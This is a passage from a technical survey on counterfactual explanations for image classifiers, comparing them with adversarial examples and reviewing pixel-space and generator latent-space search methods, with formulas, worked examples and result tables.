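- A counterfactual is an input $x'$ with $f(x')\neq f(x)$ for which $d(x,x')$ is as small as possible. Its new label may be right or wrong.
- An adversarial is an input $x'$ with $f(x')\neq f(x)$ and $d(x,x')<\epsilon$ whose new label is wrong. The attacker chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$.

The second difference, which Freiesleben considers less important, is how far the altered input may be from the original. An attacker can accept any image within $\epsilon$ of the original and may prefer one well past the decision boundary, since such images fool other models more often. An explanation is worse if it changes the input more than necessary. Suppose two altered versions of a loan application are both approved, and the second differs from the first only in that it also changes the applicant's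 gender. Someone who sees only the second version will think gender affected the decision, though it did not.

The thought experiment shows that the concepts differ, but for real classifiers the definitions overlap. If a person sees no difference between the original image and the closest image under L2 that gets a new label, the second image is a counterfactual because it is the closest, and an adversarial example because its label is wrong. Freiesleben excludes such cases only later, when he defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of the counterfactual that a person can understand. This definition brings back Browne and Swift's criterion.

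An image that a classifier labels wrongly can still be useful to an auditor. If reddening the cheeks of an unsmiling face makes a classifier label it "smiling", the altered face meets the definition of an adversarial example, but it also shows the auditor that the classifier uses cheek color as a shortcut for detecting smiles.

Applying the definition requires someone to supply the true label. Freiesleben calls the lack of a formal account of misclassification a weakness of the adversarial literature. He suggests defining adversarial examples as small changes that alter the prediction but affect only causally irrelevant features, though he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

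### Whether a better distance could settle it

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree with Browne and Swift that the appeal to possible worlds fails, because realistic adversarial images exist, but disagree with them about distances. They think a metric built from the features of robust models can separate explanations from adversarial examples, and they use it to guide a path through a generator's latent space.

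Freiesleben argued that a distance metric that matches human judgment may not exclude adversarial examples. The adversarial images of Szegedy and Goodfellow look almost identical to the originals, so such a metric must place them very close, and a search for the closest image would still find them. He suspects that the classifier is partly at fault because it may not have learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

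This objection applies to distances that measure how visible a change is, but not to those that measure how unusual it is. In the two-feature example, amplifying a faint pattern to ten times its normal strength is a large change under the Mahalanobis distance, even if nobody can see it.

The objection applies to the metric of Zaher and colleagues, because the features of a robust model hardly respond to small perturbations. But their method also considers only images that the generator can produce, and its initial path ends at a real example of the target class, a choice they call critical. Any success is therefore partly due to the generator and this initial path.

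### Realistic images with the wrong label

If noise were the only problem, it would be enough to restrict the search to realistic images. Stutz and colleagues tested this with what they call on-manifold adversarial examples. For an image with true label $y$, this is an altered image $\tilde x$ that satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other class } y' .$$

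Here $p$ is the true data distribution. The classifier gives the wrong answer, although the original class is still the most probable for such an image.

To find these images, they trained a separate generator for each class, combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. They encoded a test image, changed each number in its code by at most 0.3 to increase the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. A generator trained only on eights should produce another eight. In the resulting images, which the classifier mislabeled, a handwritten 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. Such images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

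Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on normal test images, and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes on plausible images, found by deliberate search. The experiment depends on the generators preserving the true class, and nobody checked this by asking people what they saw in the images. On CelebA faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female, most of the altered images were not very realistic.

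Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, asked people what their images showed. They set the class for a generator to draw, then adjusted its latent code until the classifier under attack gave a different label. Five workers chose a class or "N/A" for each image, and the majority vote decided its label. On unaltered MNIST digits, the majority vote was correct 99.6% of the time.

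All three classifiers in the table had undergone adversarial training. An attack with generated images succeeds if the classifier gives the incorrect label the attack was targeting and most workers still see the class the generator was told to draw.

| Images | Small pixel perturbations | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN digits | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA faces, male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

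The columns are not directly comparable, because the pixel attacks were limited to small perturbations and could target any wrong label. The right-hand column still shows that people and a robust classifier can disagree about images with no added noise.

The images were recognisable but not perfect. In a separate test on digits, workers who saw a generated image next to a real one picked out the fake 76.8% of the time for images made against one classifier and 78.2% for another. Guessing would give 50%. Song and colleagues generated the images from scratch, so there was also no original to compare them with.

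Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, encoded an original image, tried random codes in a widening range around its code until the label changed, and kept the closest code that changed it. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people judged 88% of the images made against a random forest to look handwritten, and 71% of those made against a more accurate neural network. The researchers did not ask people which digit they saw.

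That omission matters more in their second experiment, on small photographs of churches and towers. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or changed a tree into a tower. If the altered photograph now contains a tower, the classifier may be right, and the image is a counterfactual explanation even though the paper presents it as an adversarial example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger moves can change the true class.

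Staying on the manifold therefore removes noise but doesn't guarantee that the image shows the target class. The pullover without a collar and the tree that became a tower both come from searching a generator's codes, and someone has to look at the content to tell which one matches its new label.

### How similar the outputs of the two kinds of method are

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared counterfactual methods with attacks directly. For a linear classifier and the squared L2 distance, Wachter's method moves in the same direction as DeepFool and stops just short of the boundary that DeepFool reaches, so with a large $\lambda$ the explanation and the attack almost coincide. (Pawelczyk and colleagues also print a finite setting at which the two supposedly match exactly, but this does not follow from their own solution.)

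For neural networks, a local linear approximation gives upper bounds on the distance between the two outputs. The bounds are tighter when the original input is near the decision boundary and when the score's gradient is small. None of the measured distances exceeded its bound.

They also proved that the attack of Zhao and colleagues has the same objective as C-CHVAE, a method that finds counterfactuals in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The proof assumes that both use the same generator and encoder, and that C-CHVAE may change every feature.

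Pawelczyk and colleagues made their measurements on three tables of data about people, covering income, bail and credit. For income and bail, they report how similarly the methods ranked the features by how much they changed each one, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. With a neural network as the classifier, Wachter's method had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. The correlations between C-CHVAE and Zhao's attack were 0.98 and 1.00. Correlations were only 0.63 to 0.74 between a method that searches the inputs and one that searches a latent space, regardless of which was the explanation method and which was the attack.

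On these tabular data, a method's output depends more on where it searches than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack. Because none of the data were images, the correlations cannot show how often an image method produces a change that people can see.

### A test for a single pair of images

The name of the method doesn't establish whether an image is an explanation or an adversarial example, so the reader has to examine the images. Three questions cover most of what the criteria above share.

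One test is whether a person sees features of the target class in the altered image. This can be checked by showing both images to someone who doesn't know the target class, and asking what has changed and which class the altered image shows. A viewer who already knows the target may find traces of it anywhere. Song and colleagues' procedure is a good model because it used the majority answer from five people and let them answer "N/A".

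A second, independently trained classifier can help distinguish an explanation from an adversarial example. Song and colleagues took MNIST images that had fooled the classifier they attacked and gave them to five others, which still labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. When the attack had also added a small optimised noise pattern, the range fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%. If the second classifier disagrees with the first, this suggests that the change exploits a weakness of one particular model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the change is meaningful, because classifiers trained on the same photographs can share a shortcut. A model trained on photographs from another source therefore provides a better check.

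To test whether the image is realistic, a person can compare it with a real photograph of the target class and try to tell which one is artificial. The second classifier cannot test this. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can receive the intended label from an additional classifier and still not look real to a person.

| What people see | Second classifier | Realistic? | Likely interpretation |
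|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the target class | Target class | Yes | Counterfactual explanation |
| No change | Original class | Yes | Ordinary adversarial example |
| A visible change, but still the original class | Original class | Yes | On-manifold adversarial example, possibly a shortcut |
| A visible change, but still the original class | Target class | Yes | Possibly a shortcut or weakness that both classifiers share |
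| Features of the target class | Target class | No | The right content, but artefacts may have helped to change the label |

The third and fourth rows are worth following up, because a visible cue such as a copyright tag can be tested on real photographs. A pair in the first row can still mislead, because an image with a clearly raised mouth may also contain a faint pattern that was the main cause of the label change. None of the three questions would reliably reveal that pattern.

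## Searching over pixels

The most direct way to make a counterfactual image is to change the original image's pixels, guided only by the classifier. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used this approach so that the classifier itself would determine which changes appear, without a generator's influence. With a standard classifier, the search nearly always produces noise, but with a robust one it can produce meaningful changes, such as adding stripes to a horse.

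### Gradient steps inside a ball

The weight $\lambda$ in Wachter's objective has no direct interpretation, so pixel methods often use a fixed budget instead:

$$\max_{x}\;\log P(t\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon,\quad x\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $t$. The images within distance $\epsilon$ of the original form a ball whose shape depends on the norm, usually L1, L2 or L∞. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.

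Projected gradient ascent repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of $\log P(t\mid x)$ with respect to the pixels, and move the image a short way along it.
2. If the image has left the ball, move it to the nearest point inside. For L2 this shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$, and for L∞ it caps each pixel's change at $\epsilon$.
3. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

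This search looks for the image within the budget that the classifier assigns to the new label with the most confidence. That image is usually further from the original than the closest image with the new label, so it changes more than an explanation should by Freiesleben's standard. Trying several radii and keeping the smallest one that produces the new label reduces the unnecessary change.

Confidence is also hard to compare between models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident when they are right, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. To make models comparable, Augustin and colleagues rescale each model's outputs so that its confidence matches its accuracy before they compare counterfactuals.

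### What each norm does on a standard classifier

For a small ball, the classifier is nearly linear, and the best change has a simple form. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$ and no value hits black or white, the change is

$$\delta_i = c\;\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{\frac{1}{p-1}},$$

where the radius fixes the constant $c$. Suppose one value has a gradient ten times as large as another's.

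| Norm | Ratio of the two changes | Typical appearance with a noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 to 1 | Even grain over the whole image |
| L2 | 10 to 1 | Uneven grain, stronger where the gradient is larger |
| L1 | All of it on the larger | A few pixels with extreme colours |

The norm determines how the search spreads the gradient over the image, but it cannot make a noisy gradient meaningful. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradients of standard networks and found no coherent pattern. When Augustin and colleagues ran the L2 search on a standard network, its confidence in the target class immediately became very high, but only high-frequency noise appeared in the image.

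One reason is that the training data do little to constrain a classifier in directions that leave the data manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues, which shows that one can add a function to a classifier that is zero everywhere on the manifold. This changes no prediction there but can give the gradient a wide range of new off-manifold components. Two classifiers that agree on every real photograph can therefore produce quite different noise. In trained networks, however, the architecture and the training procedure also constrain the gradients.

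Tsipras and colleagues give another reason, using an invented dataset with two labels. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many others each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With 150,528 of these weak features and a shift of 0.01 in each, their average predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. An L∞ attack can reverse all of these shifts by changing each feature by 0.02, which is too little to notice in any single feature. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on these data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial training sets a linear classifier's weights on the weak features to zero, which lowers its accuracy to 95%.

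In this example, the imperceptible change reflects real evidence about the label that the classifier uses but a person cannot see. The noise from a standard classifier may therefore mix predictive patterns with accidents of training, and a viewer cannot distinguish the two by looking only at the image.

### Early results with robust classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks follow edges and other visible features. They then ran the search with a much larger radius than the one used in training. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, for example, the L2 radius was 1 in training and 40 in the search. The robust networks' images often looked like another class, while the standard networks' images looked like noisy copies of the original.

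Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to edit pictures. They trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, apples from oranges, and summer from winter scenes, then took 80 gradient steps of length 0.5 within an L2 radius of 60. The search added stripes to horses and changed the colour of fruit. Their full ImageNet model generated recognisable objects even though it labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, so high accuracy was not essential.

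In one failure, a horse and zebra classifier trained for L∞ robustness seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected. The failed edit is still useful as an explanation because it exposes a shortcut the classifier uses.

Augustin and colleagues presented the search as a method for counterfactual explanations. They also changed the training, because adversarially trained networks can be very confident about images that contain no object from any of their classes. Their method, RATIO, adds unrelated images to adversarial training and trains the network to have low confidence everywhere in a ball around each one. On CIFAR-10, one RATIO model reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for a standard network and 90.8% for ordinary adversarial training at twice the radius. The counterfactuals showed pointed ears when the target was a cat and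 antlers when it was a deer. On larger photographs, the target features were visible but often misaligned, which made the images recognizable as synthetic.

### Why robust gradients follow the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain these results by comparing a classifier's sensitivity on and off the manifold. At any image, the tangent directions are those that stay on the manifold for a very short step. Let $g$ be the gradient of one class output $f$, and $g_\perp$ the part of it perpendicular to the tangent directions. Let $u$ be random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and $u_\perp$ its perpendicular part. Their first theorem amounts to

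$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_\perp)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\|g_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the classifier's response to noise comes from off-manifold noise. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the classifier hardly responds to off-manifold noise, its gradient lies close to the tangent directions, and vice versa.

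Tiny noise $u$ changes the output by $g\cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. With only the perpendicular noise, the mean square is $\sigma^2\|g_\perp\|^2$, so $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio of the two.

In the earlier two-feature example, the gradient was $(1,10)$. If we treat the nuisance feature as the off-manifold direction, it accounts for $100/101$, or 99%, of the squared gradient norm. Reducing its weight from 10 to 0.1 lowers that share to 1%, so an L2 search moves almost entirely along the content feature.

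The theorem assumes that images lie on a smooth manifold, that $f$ is differentiable and that the noise is very small. For larger noise, it also needs assumptions about the manifold's curvature. The theorem does not establish whether robust training makes a classifier insensitive specifically to changes that leave the manifold, since adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in all directions equally.

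Srinivas and colleagues argue that it does, because only sensitivity along the manifold helps to separate the classes. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy on the training data, but reducing sensitivity off the manifold does not. They call this a hypothesis and support it with experiments.

A second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which is computed from the true distribution of every class. Its gradient combines the gradients of the class densities, which the proof assumes are tangent to the manifold. Anything independent of the label cancels out, so if cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every background, the gradient is zero on the background. A watermark that appears mostly with one class is not independent of the label, so even this classifier may respond to it. In a dataset with many diverse classes, every part of the image may depend on the label.

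In their main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 tangent directions at each image. They then perturbed the images by a fixed length, either along these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the output changed.

- With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes.
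- With moderate robust training, the reaction to off-manifold changes fell below the reaction to on-manifold changes, which stayed roughly constant.
- With very strong robust training, both reactions fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The similarity rose as robustness increased to a moderate level, then declined as robustness increased further.

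The perturbation test is weaker than the theorem's condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the estimated manifold has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 directions off it. A network that reacts equally to random changes of the same length on and off the manifold would have about 96% of its squared gradient off the manifold. A network can therefore react more to changes along the manifold and still have a gradient far from the tangent directions. The similarity to the diffusion model is more direct evidence, though that model is only a substitute for the ideal classifier.

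### A norm between L1 and L2

The choice of norm matters again with a robust classifier, because its gradient contains meaningful visual features. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) compared L1 and L2 balls on robust ImageNet models. The L2 search changed the background as well as the object, while the L1 search kept its changes to the object but gave individual pixels unnatural, extreme colours.

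The formula for the best small change explains both failures. L2 changes every pixel in proportion to its gradient, and a photograph can have many background pixels with small gradients. L1 changes only the pixels with the largest gradients until they reach black or white. Boreiko and colleagues chose L1.5, for which the change grows with the square of the gradient. If 1,000 values on the object have a gradient of 1 and 100,000 in the background have a gradient of 0.1, the background receives half of the squared length of the change under L2 and 1% under L1.5.

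Ordinary projected gradient steps need a quick way to find the nearest point in the ball, and none is available for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the ball:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of $\log P(t\mid x)$ at the current image $x^k$.
2. Among all valid images in the ball around the original, find the image $s^k$ that lies furthest along $g$. Its difference from the original is
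$$\delta_i=\min\Big\{r_i,\ \Big(\frac{|g_i|}{p\mu}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\Big\}\operatorname{sign}(g_i),$$
where $r_i$ is the room left before the value reaches black or white. Sorting the pixel values gives the number $\mu$ that makes the change use the whole budget.
3. Move part of the way towards it: $x^{k+1}=(1-\eta_k)\,x^k+\eta_k\,s^k$. Every point between two images in the ball is also in the ball, so no projection is necessary.
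4. Set the step size to $\eta_k=M/(2+\sqrt{k})$. $M$ starts at 2, and the algorithm multiplies it by 0.75 whenever progress stalls.

The appendix gives the step size as $M/\sqrt{k+2}$. With $M=2$, this exceeds 1 in the first steps and could move the image out of the ball, so the version above is safer to implement. They ran 75 steps from each of five random starts and kept the image with the highest target probability.

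For ImageNet they used an L1.5 radius of 50. The resulting changes had an average L2 length of 11.0, close to the radius of 12 in the L2 comparison. The table gives their results, and two of its rows convert each radius into pixel values for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 400 | 50 | 12 |
| Values the budget could turn from black to white | 400 | 353 | 144 |
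| Grey levels per value if spread evenly | 0.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| FID, L2-robust model | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| FID, the same model after fine-tuning | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap of the change with the object (1 = perfect) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| People who found the image realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| People who saw meaningful target features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| People who found the change subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

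The FID rows average two scores, one for ordinary test images and one for unusual images that need a larger change. Without the unusual images, a method that changed nothing would get the best score. L1.5 beats L2 on FID only after fine-tuning, which made the model robust to L1 and L∞ perturbations as well.

In the user study, 18 machine learning researchers judged counterfactuals for 94 images made with the fine-tuned model. L1.5 did better than L2 on realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety, and the two did equally well on meaningful features. The test treats the answers as independent, but each person judged many images, so the realism result is less certain than its p-value suggests. Participants called the images realistic less than 40% of the time, even with the best norm.

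More recent work supports an intermediate norm, though not 1.5 specifically. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four datasets. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance of sparse and smooth changes. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers were usually between 1.4 and 1.5 and varied more. The study tested adversarial attacks and did not assess whether the changes showed the target class.

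The kind of robustness also matters, and a good robustness score does not guarantee readable counterfactuals. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Boreiko and colleagues tested, one trained on noisy images kept 71.4% accuracy under L2 attacks, but its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class.

### What this offers for a standard classifier

These counterfactuals explain only the robust classifier that produced them, and most classifiers in use are not robust. Boreiko and colleagues show that on a standard network, even the L1.5 search produces high confidence without meaningful changes to the image.

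Counterfactuals from a robust network trained on the same data can still suggest shortcuts to test. Boreiko and colleagues noticed text-like marks in counterfactuals for the apple class "Granny Smith". They checked the class's 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from one stock-photo company. They then added that company's watermark to test photographs and measured precision, the share of images classified as "Granny Smith" that belonged to the class.

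| Model | Precision before | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, fine-tuned | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Larger standard network, trained on additional data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

Both standard networks used the same shortcut. The evidence for this comes from the altered photographs, and the counterfactuals were used only to choose which alterations to try. The same method also found that diving cages served as a shortcut for "white shark" and human fingers for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs.

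Failing to find a shortcut this way is only weak evidence that none exists. Robust training discourages a network from using faint patterns, so a standard network may depend on a cue that the robust one ignores. A search can also fail because the budget was too small. Even an L1.5 radius of 100 was not enough to turn a football into a tennis ball, because too many black and white pixels had to become yellow. The classifier's confidence stayed below 80%, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more.

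Someone who can replace the classifier could deploy a robust one and explain that instead. The loss of accuracy may be small on simple data, as with RATIO on CIFAR-10, but the L2-robust ImageNet model was 57.9% accurate, against 76.0% for a standard network of the same architecture. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes another option, a training term that pulls the classifier's gradients towards tangent directions estimated with an image autoencoder. It also links closer alignment with these directions to greater vulnerability to model inversion, an attack that reconstructs private training data.

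Someone who has to explain an existing standard classifier needs another way to keep the search near real images, such as a generator.

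## Searching in the latent space of a generator

A search can adjust the latent code from which a generator makes the image, rather than the pixels themselves. This rules out noise patterns that the generator cannot produce, even if they would greatly raise the classifier's score for the target class.

### From photograph to counterfactual

Let $x_0$ be the original image, $e$ the encoder, $g$ the generator, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the target class. The search has four steps:

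1. Encode the image to get its code, $z=e(x_0)$.
2. Decode the code and compute the classifier's loss $\ell$ for the target class on the image $g(z)$.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the code, and move the code a short way in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the classifier assigns $g(z)$ to the target class, or give up after a fixed number of attempts.

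The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator, so the search requires full access to both networks. Neither needs retraining, and the same face generator can work with many face classifiers.

The decoded image $g(e(x_0))$ differs a little from the photograph even before the search changes the latent code. These differences come from the encoder and the generator and give no information about the classifier, so a viewer should see this reconstruction next to the counterfactual. It is also worth checking that the classifier gives the reconstruction the original label, because otherwise the label changed before the search began.

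### What each method minimises

An early version of the search is xGEM, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, defined by

$$\min_z\; d\big(x_0,g(z)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z)),t\big).$$

This is Wachter's objective, restricted to images that the generator can make. The distance $d$ compares the decoded image with the original in image space, and Joshi and colleagues leave its exact form open. (Their printed update adds the gradient to the code, but minimising the loss requires subtracting it.)

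They used the search to look for bias in classifiers that label CelebA faces as black-haired or blond. They trained one classifier on all faces with either hair colour and a second only on black-haired men and blond women. A separate network then predicted CelebA's male or female label for each counterfactual. This label changed in 17.0% of the first classifier's counterfactuals and 43.2% of the second's. For blond women, the figures were 4.8% and 50.2%.

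Among black-haired men, the label changed 45.5% of the time even with the first classifier. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the classifier or the generator could have linked blond hair with women. Since both classifiers used the same generator, the difference between their percentages is better evidence of bias than either one alone.

The same group developed REVISE for people who want to know how to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. In Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, $\lambda$ multiplies the distance instead of the loss:

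$$\min_z\; \ell\big(f(g(z)),t\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x_0,g(z)\big).$$

The distance is again between inputs, and a larger $\lambda$ now keeps the result closer to the original. The printed loop continues while the label is wrong *or* steps remain, so it would keep running after a success until the steps ran out, and it would never end if the label stayed wrong. An implementation needs "and" instead of "or". REVISE is mostly known as a method for tabular data, but Joshi and colleagues also ran it on CelebA faces.

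DiVE, which Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2021, searches for several counterfactuals of one image at once. Its loss has a classification term, a closeness term and a diversity term. The closeness term adds the L1 distance between the images to the L1 norm of the change in the code, and the diversity term penalises code changes that point in similar directions. DiVE uses a variational autoencoder trained to store separate features in separate numbers of the code, so a sparse change to the code should alter few features. Diverse counterfactuals are useful in an audit because a single one may show only one of the cues that can flip the label.

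Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term. Their method, Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, raises the target probability of $g(z)$ until it passes a threshold, usually 0.99. They argue that distance should be measured along the manifold, which for a flow corresponds to straight-line distance between codes, but their search doesn't minimise that distance. The result stays close to the original only because the search starts at the original's code and stops at the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 can take the search well past the decision boundary.

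| Method | Terms in the loss | Where the distance is measured |
|---|---|---|
| xGEM | Classification, distance | Between images |
| REVISE | Classification, distance | Between images |
| DiVE | Classification, distance, diversity | Between images and between codes |
| Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals | Classification | No distance term |

Setting $\lambda$ to zero turns REVISE into the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, who compared the two on CelebA with the same flow and classifier. A larger $\lambda$ gave images closer to the originals, especially in pixels. But these images took longer to find, and an independently trained support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, was less likely to assign them to the target class. This would be expected if the pixel distance pulls the search towards adversarial examples.

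They also tried the random search of Zhao and colleagues in the same flow. It took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded in 438 of 500 attempts. A flow's codes are long, so a random search has too many directions to try.

Other methods use the classifier's outputs to train the generator. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues trained a GAN that gradually exaggerates the features of a class. StylEx (Lang and colleagues, 2021) finds individual style settings of a StyleGAN2 generator that affect the classifier's output. Such methods can produce clear images, but explaining another classifier requires training another generator.

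### How a plain latent step moves the image

The Jacobian $J$ of the generator shows how the image responds to the code: each column gives the change in every pixel value per unit change in one code number. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top\nabla\ell$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A step of size $\eta$ changes the code by $-\eta J^\top\nabla\ell$. For a small step, the image changes by $J$ times that amount:

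$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,JJ^\top\nabla\ell .$$

A search over pixels would change the image by $-\eta\nabla\ell$, so the latent search differs only by the matrix $JJ^\top$. The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives perpendicular directions in code space that $J$ maps to perpendicular directions in image space. Each direction's singular value is the distance the image moves per unit of code along that direction. $JJ^\top$ multiplies the gradient's component along each of these image directions by the square of the singular value, and removes any component outside their span.

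Take two directions with singular values 10 and 0.1, and a pixel gradient of $(0.1,\,1)$ along them. The squares are 100 and 0.01, so the image moves in the direction

$$(100\times0.1,\;0.01\times1)=(10,\,0.01),$$

up to sign and step size. The gradient was ten times as strong along the second direction, but the image moves a thousand times as far along the first.

These are the raised mouth and the faint pattern from the earlier two-feature example, measured in units a tenth as large. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution and the generator is linear, $JJ^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the images, and a plain latent step points in the same direction as the Mahalanobis answer. A real generator is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies from code to code and $JJ^\top$ is a local version of the covariance.

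The theory of Dombrowski and colleagues uses the same idea. They model the data as a thin layer around the manifold and let the layer's thickness shrink to zero. For a well-trained flow, they prove that the multipliers in $JJ^\top$ for directions leading out of the layer also shrink to zero. A second theorem gives the same result for autoencoders and GANs, provided that the generator can produce the whole data manifold and that its range extends beyond the layer in those directions. For example, if a path of length 2 in code space crosses a layer 0.02 thick, the image moves about 0.01 per unit of code, so the multiplier is about $0.01^2 = 0.0001$.

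Real data have some thickness, so the multipliers are small but not zero. In the example above, the faint pattern would dominate again if its gradient were more than 10,000 times that of the mouth. The movements along many weak directions can also add up. A flow for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 directions. If 10,000 of them had a singular value of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, their combined movement would have length 1, compared with 10 for the mouth. The theorems also don't exclude on-manifold adversarial examples, because these need no movement out of the layer.

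The experiments support the theory for the flows that Dombrowski and colleagues trained. On four image datasets, the Jacobians had a few large singular values and many small ones. When the search turned handwritten fours into nines, it closed the gap at the top of the digit without changing the stroke width or slant. On video frames from a shopping mall, the model counted pedestrians instead of assigning a class. Raising its count by latent search made people appear at the edge of the frame or around dark patches. A second, independently trained network also counted more people in these images, but images from a pixel search affected its count much less.

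### The pullback metric

The effect of a plain latent step depends on how the generator scales its codes. Suppose we multiply one number in the code by ten and adjust the generator so that it still makes the same images. The singular value for that direction falls to a tenth of what it was, and its multiplier to a hundredth. The search would then take a different route through the same set of images.

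The dependence disappears if code steps are measured by the change they cause in the image. A small step $v$ in the code moves the image by $Jv$, and the squared length of that movement is

$$\|Jv\|^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v .$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is called the pullback metric because it pulls the image space's measure of distance back to the code space. In the example, its diagonal entries are 100 and 0.01, so a code step of 0.1 has length 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The metric varies with the code because $J$ does. A smoothly varying metric of this kind is called a Riemannian metric.

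Image changes can be measured with metrics other than pixel distance. If a matrix $G_X$ defines the size of small changes to the image, the pullback metric on the latent space is $J^\top G_X J$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. To measure changes by their effect on the features $h$ of some network, we can set $G_X=J_h^\top J_h$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$.

For a linear classifier, the cheapest change under a metric $G$ pointed along $G^{-1}w$. The same reasoning gives the best small step in code space, with $J^\top\nabla\ell$ in place of $w$ and $J^\top J$ in place of $G$. The image then moves by

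$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\nabla\ell=-\eta\,P\,\nabla\ell .$$

$P$ projects the pixel gradient onto the generator's tangent plane, the set of small image changes that the generator can make from the current code. It removes everything else and leaves the rest as it was. (The inverse exists only if every code direction changes the image.)

In the example, both directions lie in the tangent plane, so the corrected step moves the image along $(0.1,\,1)$, the original pixel gradient. If the loss and the generator are both linear, the changes needed to lower the loss by 1 have these sizes:

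| Step | Change in the image | Change in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain latent step | (9.90, 0.0099) | (0.990, 0.099) |
| Corrected by $J^\top J$ | (0.099, 0.990) | (0.0099, 9.90) |

The corrected step changes the pixels about a tenth as much but moves the code about ten times as far. If the codes follow a standard bell curve, a code value of 9.90 is far outside the range used to train the generator. The result is the same one the L2 distance produced earlier, the faint pattern at 9.9 times its usual strength.

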